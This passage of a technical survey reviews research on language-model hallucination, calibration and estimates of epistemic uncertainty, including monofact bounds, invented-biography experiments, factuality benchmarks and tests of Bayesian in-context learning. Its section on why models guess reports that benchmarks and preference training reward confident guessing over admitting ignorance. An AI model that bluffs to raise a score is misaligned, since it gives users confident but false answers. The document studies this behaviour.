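with a slightly different measure of miscalibration. In the example with 1,000 statements, a classifier that accepts only what it has seen rejects the 20% of true statements that are new. True statements make up half the test, so its error is 10%, and twice that is again 0.2. Accepting every unseen statement would be worse, because the classifier would then be wrong about nearly all the false half. For birthdays, the correction for the number of wrong dates is now only 1/364.

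The bound uses the facts that occurred once only to estimate how much is missing from the training data, and a model may have learned every one of them perfectly. A model can avoid the minimum by being miscalibrated. For example, a model that only repeats its training statements never produces a false statement, but it gives zero probability to the 20% of real text that is new. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 0.2, which lowers the minimum to zero. A model that answers "I don't know" is also miscalibrated, because ordinary text rarely continues that way. Kalai and Vempala conclude that good predictors of text may need further training before they are reliable sources of facts.

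They also show that no general proof could give a much higher minimum. Their example is a calibrated model that states a random seen fact 80% of the time and a random unseen statement 20% of the time, so at most 20% of its statements are false.

### Varying how often facts repeat

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships by changing how often facts recur. They drew each fact's number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts very many copies, and sampled the training data from the resulting pool. Changing the distribution's shape changed the monofact rate.

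The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Every training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the theory because miscalibration rose too.

After "drama", a bigram model can pick any year that followed "drama" in training, whatever the film, so it can make false statements by joining parts of true ones. Duplicating the whole training set would reduce the monofact rate to zero but leave the model's probabilities, and therefore its rate of false statements, unchanged. Copies are not independent samples, so the Good–Turing estimate no longer works, and a low monofact rate suggests few false statements only if facts repeat in the source itself.

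Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four pretrained transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, in one of several wordings. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models learned faster and made fewer false statements when writing freely.

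**Deliberate miscalibration.** The bound suggests that making a model less calibrated could make it more truthful. In one bigram experiment, Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training statements, which in some cases halved the share of false statements the model generated. For T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. At a monofact rate of about 28%, false statements fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on questions about a particular person stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

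The 40% figure does not hold for the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current language models. Repetition late in training increased their false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by only 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. Miao and Kearns suspect that the two families differ because they use different kinds of attention.

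Upweighting shifts probability toward the repeated biographies and away from statements the model is unsure about. It doesn't teach the model anything about other people. A model that wrote the same true biography every time would get a perfect score, and Miao and Kearns warn that upweighted models may bring up the favoured facts too often.

### The same theory applied to discoveries

A model that never goes beyond its training data can't discover anything. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) treats the monofact rate as a measure of the opportunity for discovery as well as of risk.

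If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model would almost never guess a true one. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If the candidates a model proposes have an average probability of 10%, it makes nine false proposals for every discovery, and at 50% it makes one. Apart from calibration and sampling errors, the expected rate of discoveries is at most β times the monofact rate. With a monofact rate of 0.2 and β = 0.5, the limit is 0.1.

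They fine-tuned two language models, with 20 and 12 billion weights, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, then tested them on materials that first appeared in a database after the training data ended. They kept the training sets the same size and varied the share of examples whose chemical system (the set of elements in the material) occurred only once. The models found more of the new materials as this share rose, and a second task, on DNA sequences, gave the same result. When the test materials came from the same period as the training data, false proposals also increased with this share, as the theory predicts.

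The trend persisted when every training set contained the same number of chemical systems, so variety alone does not explain it. Training for three or five passes through the data instead of one eliminated the trend and made calibration worse at high monofact rates.

However, a chemical system that occurs once is not quite the same as a fact that occurs once. Water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same system, so a formula can occur only once while its system is common. The researchers also chose the examples to reach a given rate, so the rate no longer estimates how much is missing from a natural source. The experiments are good evidence that rarely seen systems help a model propose new materials, but weaker evidence that the Good–Turing argument explains why.

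### Facts the model has seen but not learned

Hron and colleagues studied errors about facts that did occur in training. They used Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and the name of a song. They wrote every statement in the same format and trained transformers with 3 million to 1.6 billion weights from scratch. Each statement occurred once per pass through the data. To test a transformer, they gave it a subject and a relation and checked whether the object it produced was in the database.

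After the longest training on about 6.5 million statements, the largest network answered falsely about 5% of the time when asked about facts it had seen. For facts it hadn't seen, no network's rate of false answers fell below 50%, and many of these facts, like song titles and birth dates, cannot be inferred. Nearly every fact was a monofact, meaning it appeared only once, within a single pass through the data, yet the best networks rarely got these facts wrong. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which applies to unseen facts in freely generated text, not to answers about seen facts.

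Learning the facts took 20 or more passes over the training data, when one or a few was usual, and a network about ten times larger than the standard rule of the time recommended for that amount of data. For a given network and number of passes, training on ten times as many statements raised the error rate on seen facts because there was more to memorize. With ordinary text, more data usually helps, and Hron and colleagues suggest this is because such text repeats facts and phrases.

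Long training also eventually worsened performance on unseen facts. Always choosing the most probable token reduced false answers about seen facts from 5% to about 1.5%. But many questions in the database have several right answers, such as who wrote a paper, and the network gave fewer of them with this method. As with upweighting, part of the gain in truthfulness came from giving less varied answers.

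Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognize each network's false answers. The best detectors were copies of the network itself with all their weights retrained for the task. Larger and longer-trained networks made fewer errors, but their detectors scored worse. The researchers concluded that the errors of larger networks are harder to detect.

Their measure makes this conclusion uncertain. It combines recall (the share of false answers that the detector flags) with precision (the share of flagged answers that are false), and they describe it as independent of how common false answers are. Precision does depend on that, however. Take a detector that flags 80% of false answers and 5% of true ones:

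| Share of answers that are false | Flagged and false | Flagged but true | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 2.5% | 94% |
| 5% | 4% | 4.75% | 46% |

The detector distinguishes true from false answers equally well in both rows, but its precision falls by half because there are fewer errors. The errors that remain after long training may also be harder to recognize, but showing this would require a test with equal numbers of true and false answers. Low precision is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the detector, whatever the cause.

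The networks were small even by 2024 standards, and they saw each fact in only one wording. This experiment can't show whether errors become harder to recognize as models grow to today's sizes.

### Learning to recognize an unreliable source

The remaining cause of errors is false training data. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a small task in which some training statements are wrong. Each sequence contains two statements, and each pairs a subject with an attribute, such as "Churchill's nationality" with "British". In most sequences both attributes are right, and in the rest a program picks both at random. The sequences are not labeled by type.

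In the main experiment there were 512 attributes and 99% of the sequences were true. The correct probability of the right attribute in the second statement depends on the first:

| First statement | Probability of the right attribute in the second |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.99 |
| True | above 0.9999 |
| False | 0.002 |

After a false statement, the network should have high aleatoric uncertainty even though it has learned the right attribute, because the source is picking attributes at random. The first statement signals whether the source is random, like the flag in the task that mixed fixed answers with random ones, but a network can use this signal only if it has already learned the fact. Using it lowers the loss by only 0.08 bits per sequence on average, since false sequences are rare.

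A one-layer transformer learned the facts within about 1,000 training batches. It then gave the right attribute a probability close to 1 in the second statement, even when the first had been false. A linear probe could distinguish true sequences from false ones in the transformer's activations only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the transformer began to lower its confidence after false statements. When Ravfogel and colleagues made false sequences rarer, this second stage came later. It still occurred when 1 sequence in 1,000 was false, but not when all were true.

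Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a simplified network with fixed attention adjusts its confidence. The network retrieves the stored attribute for the first subject and, in effect, subtracts the attribute that the sequence gives. The two largely cancel if they match and leave a large remainder if they don't. A normalization step then rescales the whole activation vector to a fixed length, so a large remainder shrinks everything else, including the prediction for the second subject.

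For example, suppose the component for the right answer is 1. If the rest of the vector has length 1, scaling the whole vector to length 1 reduces that component to 0.71. If the rest has length 3, scaling reduces it to 0.32, and the resulting probabilities are flatter. In the trained one-layer network too, the probe could separate true from false only after normalization.

The task assumes that false statements tend to occur together. To support this, Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence about false claims, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate statement such as "she did not resign" would count as a false event.

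They also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The right answer was about 4.6 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. A linear classifier distinguished true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction of true sentences, the right answer generally became more probable, even after false sentences.

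So a pretrained model lowers its confidence in facts it has learned when the preceding text is false, and its activations contain a direction that affects this. Whether it learned to do this in the same way as the small network is unknown, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility. The small network had memorized an attribute for every subject, so it could compare a statement with the stored attribute. Because the experiment never tested it on a subject it hadn't seen, a direction that separates true statements from false ones may not separate known facts from unknown ones.

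### Why current models guess at such different rates

After pretraining, companies can train their language models to decline a question instead of inventing an answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part, or declined.

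In fall 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

The rarity of facts alone cannot explain differences this large. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was only modestly higher than its predecessor's, so the two models probably lacked many of the same facts, but the newer one guessed much less often. Kalai and Vempala's bound allows this, because a model that declines to answer no longer imitates the text it was trained on. The monofact rate can help explain why a model lacks an answer, but not whether it then guesses or declines to answer.

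A low rate alone doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, which with its rate of 11% implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered 22% of questions incorrectly, so it was worse than Carbon at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly.

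Some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The correct answer is 1, and finding it only requires counting letters in the question.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. Model A answers "I don't know" to those 40, while model B guesses.

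| | Right | Wrong | Declined | 1 point per right answer | Also minus 1 per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares language models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing, except that the models are always taking an exam. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding a few tests for false statements will not help much while the main tests reward guessing, and they want to change how the main tests are scored.

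*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that much of the training after pretraining rewards answers people prefer, and people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows which behaviour earns a higher score. How strongly test scores shape a finished model depends on how its developer trains it and chooses between versions. Developers all face much the same benchmarks, so the incentive can't by itself explain why one model guesses on 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly and another on 51%. Researchers could test the incentive's effect directly by training the same pretrained model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and comparing how often each version guesses.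 If they used invented biographies, they would also know which guesses were about people the model had never read about.

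## Modular arithmetic and simulated targets: do estimates of epistemic uncertainty measure it?

A model needs a good estimate of its own ignorance to decline exactly the questions it can't answer. Many methods estimate this ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty, and researchers usually judge an estimate by whether it is high where they expect the model to be ignorant. An artificial task allows a stricter test if its designer can calculate the correct value.

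Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, studied such estimates with modular arithmetic. Every answer in their task follows the rule

z = ax + by (mod 29),

which means dividing ax + by by 29 and keeping the remainder. The pair (a, b) is the latent task. A transformer receives triples (x, y, z), but never a or b, and has to predict z for a final pair (x, y).

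Qchohi and Rossi wanted to understand grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data early, continues to answer new questions badly for a long time, and then quite suddenly answers them well. Power and colleagues described this in 2022, also with modular arithmetic. Detecting the jump to generalization normally requires test questions with known answers, so they propose using epistemic uncertainty as a signal that doesn't need those answers.

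### What the uncertainty should be

Suppose a = 2 and b = 7, and the first triple is (3, 5, 12). For each possible a, exactly one b fits this triple, so 29 of the 841 possible pairs (a, b) remain. If these pairs are equally likely, the answer for the new input (1, 0) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 28, an entropy of 4.86 bits. A second triple, (1, 0, 2), shows that a is 2, and then only b = 7 fits the first triple, so every later answer is certain.

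As in the secret-mapping task, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, so the correct aleatoric uncertainty is zero for every prompt.

### Two approximate distributions over weights

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Qchohi and Rossi treat the network's weights as unknown quantities. Bayes' rule defines a posterior distribution over the weights given the training data, but nobody can compute it for a network with about 19 million of them. They compare two approximations:

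- **IVON** (Improved Variational Online Newton) learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight during training, instead of a single value. It treats the weights as independent and normally distributed.
- **The last-layer Laplace approximation** starts from an ordinary trained network and puts a normal distribution around the weights of its last layer. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely raises the loss. All other layers stay fixed.

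They draw 16 or 64 sets of weights from the distribution and apply the entropy split to the resulting predictions. Here the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the sampled networks' predictions, and the epistemic part measures how much those predictions disagree.

The experiments used 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 training tasks and between 30% and 80% of the 841 possible inputs (x, y). Holding back both tasks and inputs produces four kinds of data:

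| | Training inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Used for training | First test |
| New tasks | Second test | Third and hardest test |

With 256 or 512 training tasks, both the Laplace and IVON networks did well on new tasks with familiar inputs. When the inputs were also new, the Laplace networks succeeded in more settings than the IVON networks, which needed the largest shares of training inputs. Under both methods, estimated epistemic uncertainty was high with few training tasks and dropped sharply at 256 and 512.

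This drop appears between separately trained networks, so it resembles the task-diversity threshold in regression more than grokking, which happens within a single training run. The networks with 512 tasks also trained for 200,000 steps, twice as long as the others.

Qchohi and Rossi describe the collapse in epistemic uncertainty both as coinciding with grokking and as coming before it. In their training curves, uncertainty peaks before accuracy reaches their threshold for grokking. Both descriptions can be right if uncertainty begins to fall before the jump in accuracy and continues to fall during it. But uncertainty is also lower before the peak, so a single low reading can't show that a network has generalized. Anyone using uncertainty as a signal of generalization would have to watch it rise and then fall within a run.

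### Results that fit the definitions badly

The aleatoric estimate stayed high at 256 and 512 tasks, although the task involves no randomness. The estimate must therefore include epistemic uncertainty or error.

A second experiment shows how this can happen. Qchohi and Rossi took networks trained on prompts of 32 triples and varied the number of examples from 1 to 32. With more examples, accuracy rose steadily and the aleatoric estimate fell, but the epistemic estimate first rose and then dropped sharply. They suggest that the rise reflects initial uncertainty about the task. But that uncertainty is greatest with only one example, so it should make the estimate start high.

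The pattern makes more sense if the estimate measures only disagreement. Imagine two sampled networks:

| Prompt | Their predictions | Total (bits) | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One triple | Both give all 29 answers equal probability | 4.86 | 4.86 | 0 |
| A few triples | Each is certain of a different answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Many triples | Both are certain of the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

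In the first row, the correct epistemic uncertainty is 4.86 bits, but the split counts all of it as chance. As in the coin task, disagreement between networks does not measure ignorance about the latent task.

In a third experiment, Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the z values in the prompt with random numbers. Both estimates rose, and the epistemic estimate rose more under Laplace than under IVON. This slightly surprised them because they had expected mainly epistemic uncertainty to rise.

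The correct amount of aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the learner may assume. The answer to the final question was never random, so a learner who knew this should still have had zero. A learner who did not know it, and saw that half the answers in the prompt were random, could reasonably expect the next answer to be random half the time too, which would give about 3.3 bits.

Neither case should involve much epistemic uncertainty at that noise level. The true pair (a, b) would still fit about 16 of the 31 examples, while a wrong pair would typically fit one. Uncertainty about a and b becomes substantial only when most of the prompt is random. However, the networks were never trained on corrupted prompts, so the log-loss argument is no reason to expect the right answer from them.

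The estimates can't be checked against the distribution they approximate, because the exact posterior over the weights is unknown. Agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since both use a normal distribution around a single solution. If some settings of the weights memorize and others generalize, the exact posterior could include both kinds, but neither approximation is designed to represent both. The posterior over a and b is easy to calculate, so comparing it with the networks' total uncertainty at each prompt length would be a direct test.

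### What the simplified model explains

Qchohi and Rossi support their account with Bayesian linear regression, a much simpler model with no transformer or prompt. This model builds on Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2024), who showed that even linear models can appear to grok.

The model has d weights and n training examples, and λ = d/n is less than 1. Late in training, the excess error (the error above its final level) shrinks at the same exponential rate on training data and new data. But it is larger on new data by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², which is 4 when λ is 0.25 and 100 when λ is 0.81. Now count a prediction as right if its squared error is below some tolerance. The smooth fall in error then becomes a jump in accuracy, which comes later for new data. The delay is approximately

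log(1/(1 − √λ)) / [(n/σ²)(1 − √λ)² + 1/τ²],

where σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the prior variance of each weight. If the prior has little influence and n is fixed, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.81 makes the delay about 83 times as long.

The peak in epistemic uncertainty comes from measuring it as uncertainty about whether the prediction is right. If weights drawn from the current distribution give a right prediction with probability p, this uncertainty is the entropy of a coin with bias p. It is largest at p = 0.5, so it has to peak before accuracy reaches 95%, and it is the same, 0.47 bits, at 10% and 90% accuracy. In this model the uncertainty is therefore only a function of accuracy, and calculating it requires the right answers, which a signal meant to work without labels should not need.

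The usual epistemic uncertainty, about the value of y, has no such peak in the model. Under the paper's approximation, it only rises if the starting distribution over weights is uniformly narrower than the final one, only falls if it is uniformly wider, and stays constant if the two are equal. The model thus explains how gradual improvement can look like a delayed jump, but it doesn't establish that the transformer's estimate must peak, since that estimate concerns the answer and not its correctness.

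### Real inputs with simulated targets

Wizgall and colleagues avoid the unknown posterior by choosing a prior over functions instead of weights. They construct each test as follows:

1. Take the inputs from one of 13 real tables, such as measurements of wine or concrete, and discard the real targets.
2. Draw a function from a known prior. The prior is a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 decision trees, or a small neural network with random weights.
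3. Calculate the function's values at the training inputs and add normal noise of known variance.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to these data, starting from the same prior, and draw 1,000 functions from the posterior.

The posterior is correct by construction, because the prior used for inference is the one that generated the data. For Gaussian processes, it can be calculated exactly. The other two priors require long simulations that could go wrong, so the results were also checked. For all three priors, 90% intervals contained the true function's value about 90% of the time.

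The noise follows one of four patterns: constant, gradually increasing, high in two separate regions, or jumping at a boundary. The training inputs either cover the whole range or leave out the fifth of the data farthest from the centre. Together with the tables and priors, these options make 312 tasks, each generated ten times.

For squared error, the correct epistemic uncertainty is the posterior variance of the function plus the squared difference between the method's prediction and the posterior mean. In the earlier regression example, the posterior at x = 3 had a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 1.8. A method that predicts 3.0 there has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.8 + 0.6² = 2.16. If the true slope is 1, the prediction is exactly right, and a definition based on the actual error would give zero, even though nobody could have known from one example that the prediction was right.

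Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, including Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and several kinds of neural network. They scored each by the rank correlation between its estimates and the correct values across inputs, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Variational latent Gaussian processes and SNGP-Het, a neural network with a Gaussian process as its output layer, did best on both. Evidential deep learning and a method that tries to predict epistemic uncertainty directly did worst.

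Every method's epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty. The estimates largely left out the methods' systematic errors. For example, when all the ensemble's members smoothed out the same oscillation, the ensemble's estimate missed the resulting error. The ranking of the methods changed little across priors, although methods did somewhat better when the true function came from a prior like their own.

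Even the best score, 0.69, reflects only how well the estimates are ordered. If every estimate were ten times too small, the score would be the same, but the error bars would be too narrow to be useful.

In these tasks, the correct posterior variance and the correct aleatoric uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42, partly because noisy examples provide less information. In the regression example, raising the noise variance from 0.25 to 1 raises the posterior variance of the slope from 0.2 to 0.5. This also affects how to read the modular-arithmetic experiment. A joint rise in the two estimates under noise is not a fault in itself, though researchers often treat it as a failure when they rise and fall together. One needs the correct values to know whether the rise is too large.

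Some methods, such as last-layer Laplace, calculate uncertainty from the features of a single network. If the network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one, these methods cannot detect that the input is new. Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, helped networks keep the features of different inputs apart. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for four such methods, including a Laplace approximation, but did not help ensembles.

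The benchmark covers only regression on tabular data and includes no in-context learning. Its correct values also depend on the chosen priors. The neural-network prior uses only 50 hidden units, which may favour smoother functions than larger networks would produce.

### Splitting uncertainty with imagined examples

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, try to measure what weight sampling misses, ignorance about the latent task behind a prompt. Their method needs only the model's predictions:

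1. Record the entropy of the model's prediction for the question.
2. Choose an extra input, let the model predict its answer, and add the imagined example to the prompt.
3. Measure the entropy of the new prediction for the original question, averaged over the possible imagined answers.
4. Try other extra inputs and keep the lowest average.

If the model follows Bayes' rule, this average can't be lower than the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with full knowledge of the latent task. The lowest average is therefore an upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty, and the drop from the original entropy to that average is a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

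To limit the cost, they add only one imagined example at a time, which can make the bound loose. For coins, one imagined flip gives:

| Coin | Correct epistemic uncertainty (bits) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0 | 0 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 1 | 1 |

One flip gives full information about the trick coin but little about a coin of unknown bias. Two imagined flips would raise the middle bound to only 0.13. In regression, the bound also depends on the input chosen for the imagined example. For the question at x = 3, the correct epistemic variance is 1.8. An imagined example at x = 1 gives a bound of 0.8, and one at x = 3 gives 1.58.

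The bounds also assume that the order of the examples doesn't matter and that imagined answers leave the prediction unchanged on average. Language models violate both assumptions. Jayasekera and colleagues average the predictions over several orders of the examples and reject the extra inputs that shift the average prediction most. They acknowledge that passing this filter does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour. Using the question itself as the extra input usually gave the lowest aleatoric estimate, but they preferred a slightly altered question because it shifted predictions less.

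Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, received 15 examples from simple simulated regression and classification problems. Estimated epistemic uncertainty was low near the examples and grew with distance from them. It also shrank as examples were added, without the initial rise that Qchohi and Rossi saw. Aleatoric uncertainty was concentrated near the boundary between classes in classification, and was higher where the data were noisier in regression. These patterns are right, but the tests can't establish whether the amounts are, because the correct epistemic uncertainty depends on the model's prior from pretraining, which is unknown even though the source of the data is known.

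In another test, a program used the model's estimates to choose repeatedly among five buttons, one with an 80% chance of a reward and four with 60%. It favoured buttons with a high estimated reward or high uncertainty. Each try of a button should reduce the epistemic uncertainty about it, but not the randomness of its reward. In the worst 30% of runs, the program lost an average of 0.092 rewards per choice when it used epistemic variance and 0.199 when it used total variance, close to the largest possible loss of 0.2. When the chances were 70% and 50%, however, total variance gave a lower average loss over all runs in one setting.

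**Question answering.** They then gave the model 15 yes-or-no questions with answers from one dataset and tested whether high uncertainty could pick out questions from another. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Examples from | Unfamiliar questions from | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQA | HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| BoolQA | PubMedQA | 0.57 | 0.40 |
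| HotpotQA | BoolQA | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA | PubMedQA | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PubMedQA | BoolQA | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| PubMedQA | HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of the six pairs, but in three of the six it was below chance, so it tended to be higher for questions from the familiar dataset. Jayasekera and colleagues note that the datasets may not differ enough for this test. The model may also have learned about all three subjects in pretraining, in which case it may not lack the knowledge needed for questions from another dataset.

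Wizgall and colleagues tested whether detecting unfamiliar data is a good way to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They trained their 17 methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, and a simple distance measure reached an AUC of 0.98. The methods' ranking on this test closely matched their ranking when the estimates were compared with the correct values. They then selected red and white wines equally far from the training data, so that the red ones differed mainly in their combinations of properties. The two rankings no longer agreed. Ensembles now did best, with an AUC of up to 0.67, while the two methods that had tracked the correct epistemic uncertainty most closely fell to 0.53 and 0.55.

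## Do pretrained language models behave as the small models predict?

A small network in the coin-flip task trains only on coin flips, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text, where long lists of flips or input-output pairs are rare. Even so, the language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt. The log-loss argument doesn't explain this on its own, because it covers only prompts that can occur in training.

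*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposed an explanation based on an artificial language. Each document has a latent concept, such as "short biography", which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the biography concept becomes probable and so does the word "Polish". On this account, the model's answer is a posterior predictive distribution, with the concepts as the latent tasks.

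However, a prompt differs from an ordinary document because it jumps between separate examples. A biography that has just given a nationality usually goes on to an occupation, not to another person's name, so each break between examples can count as evidence against the right concept. Suppose each example is ten times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, but the break after it is only a third as probable. The odds in favour of the right concept then grow by a factor of 3.3 per example and reach about 400 to 1 after five. If the break were only a twentieth as probable, each further example would favour the rival. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept wins in the long run if the evidence for it from each example exceeds a bound on the evidence against it from the breaks.

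The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that the right concept occurs in training. It shows only which answer is most probable. A model could give "Polish" a probability of 51% or 99% and satisfy the theorem either way, so the theorem does little to show whether the probabilities are right.

Small transformers and LSTMs trained on this language learned from examples in the prompt, and the latent concepts in the training data were crucial to this. Larger networks learned better from examples even when their training loss was no lower, which the theory does not explain. The order of the examples also affected accuracy, as it does in large language models.

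### Forecasts that should not drift

The proposal is difficult to test on a real language model because nobody knows the model's prior. But researchers can check one consequence of Bayes' rule without knowing the prior, at least for data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips.

For the coin with a uniformly distributed bias, the probability of heads after 5 heads in 32 flips is 6/34, or 0.176. If the next flip lands heads, the probability rises to 7/35, or 0.200, and if it lands tails, it falls to 6/35, or 0.171. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two new forecasts average 0.176, so the expected change from an unseen flip is zero. The same holds for any number of imagined flips. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale.

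Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models' predictions are consistent with exact Bayesian prediction. They gave each model some observations, let it generate more, and repeated this many times. They then checked whether the average value drifted along the generated sequence, and whether changes in later values were correlated with earlier values. To pass, a model's results had to fall within the range that an exact Bayesian predictor would produce by chance.

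| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly passed, but GPT-4 failed for coins with 30% and 50% heads |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | Failures more frequent |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

The other models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-3. On the coin task, the largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is the reason.

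They also measured how much the share of heads varied between generated sequences, which reflects the model's uncertainty about the coin. For an ideal learner, this spread shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observed flips. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the ideal. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips.

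Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The failures on long sequences are the weakest evidence for this because, as they acknowledge, a small chance of deviating at each step adds up over a long sequence. A model with a 1% chance per flip of slipping into some other behaviour will do so at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and 63% of sequences of 100.

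A more basic limitation is that exact Bayesian inference also produces drift if the forecaster thinks the source may change. In the earlier example with two coins and occasional switches, the probability of heads was 41% for the next flip. It is 47% for the flip after that and approaches 55% for flips far in the future, because the observer gradually loses track of which coin is in use. The test therefore rejects only the combination of Bayes' rule and the assumption that the source never changes. That assumption is unsuitable for a model trained on text, where topics and patterns do change. In Xie and colleagues' artificial language, too, the examples in a prompt are not independent under the training distribution.

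Drift remains a problem for anyone who uses a model on data whose order doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that asks a model to fill in the results still missing for 50 patients in a trial. If the forecasts drift, a patient's predicted result depends on whether the model fills it in first or last, and the model's uncertainty no longer shows how much the missing data would help.

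**Drift on ordinary questions.** Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt largely removed the early drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it.

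They acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. It is also unclear what the settled distribution measures. A model's own answer is not evidence about a fact in the way that a new coin flip is evidence about the coin. The probabilities could settle simply because the model has learned from the list how varied its answers are. Jayasekera and colleagues instead respond to such failures with the filter described in the previous section.

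### Coin flips in words

A language model's predictions about a coin can be wrong either because it starts from a poor prior or because it updates badly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two errors in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They measured the next-token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" in several open models with up to about 12 billion parameters.

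When the prompt contained no flips, every model favoured heads on average across 50 wordings. The models predict how a sentence continues, so this preference may reflect writers mentioning heads more often rather than a mistake about coins.

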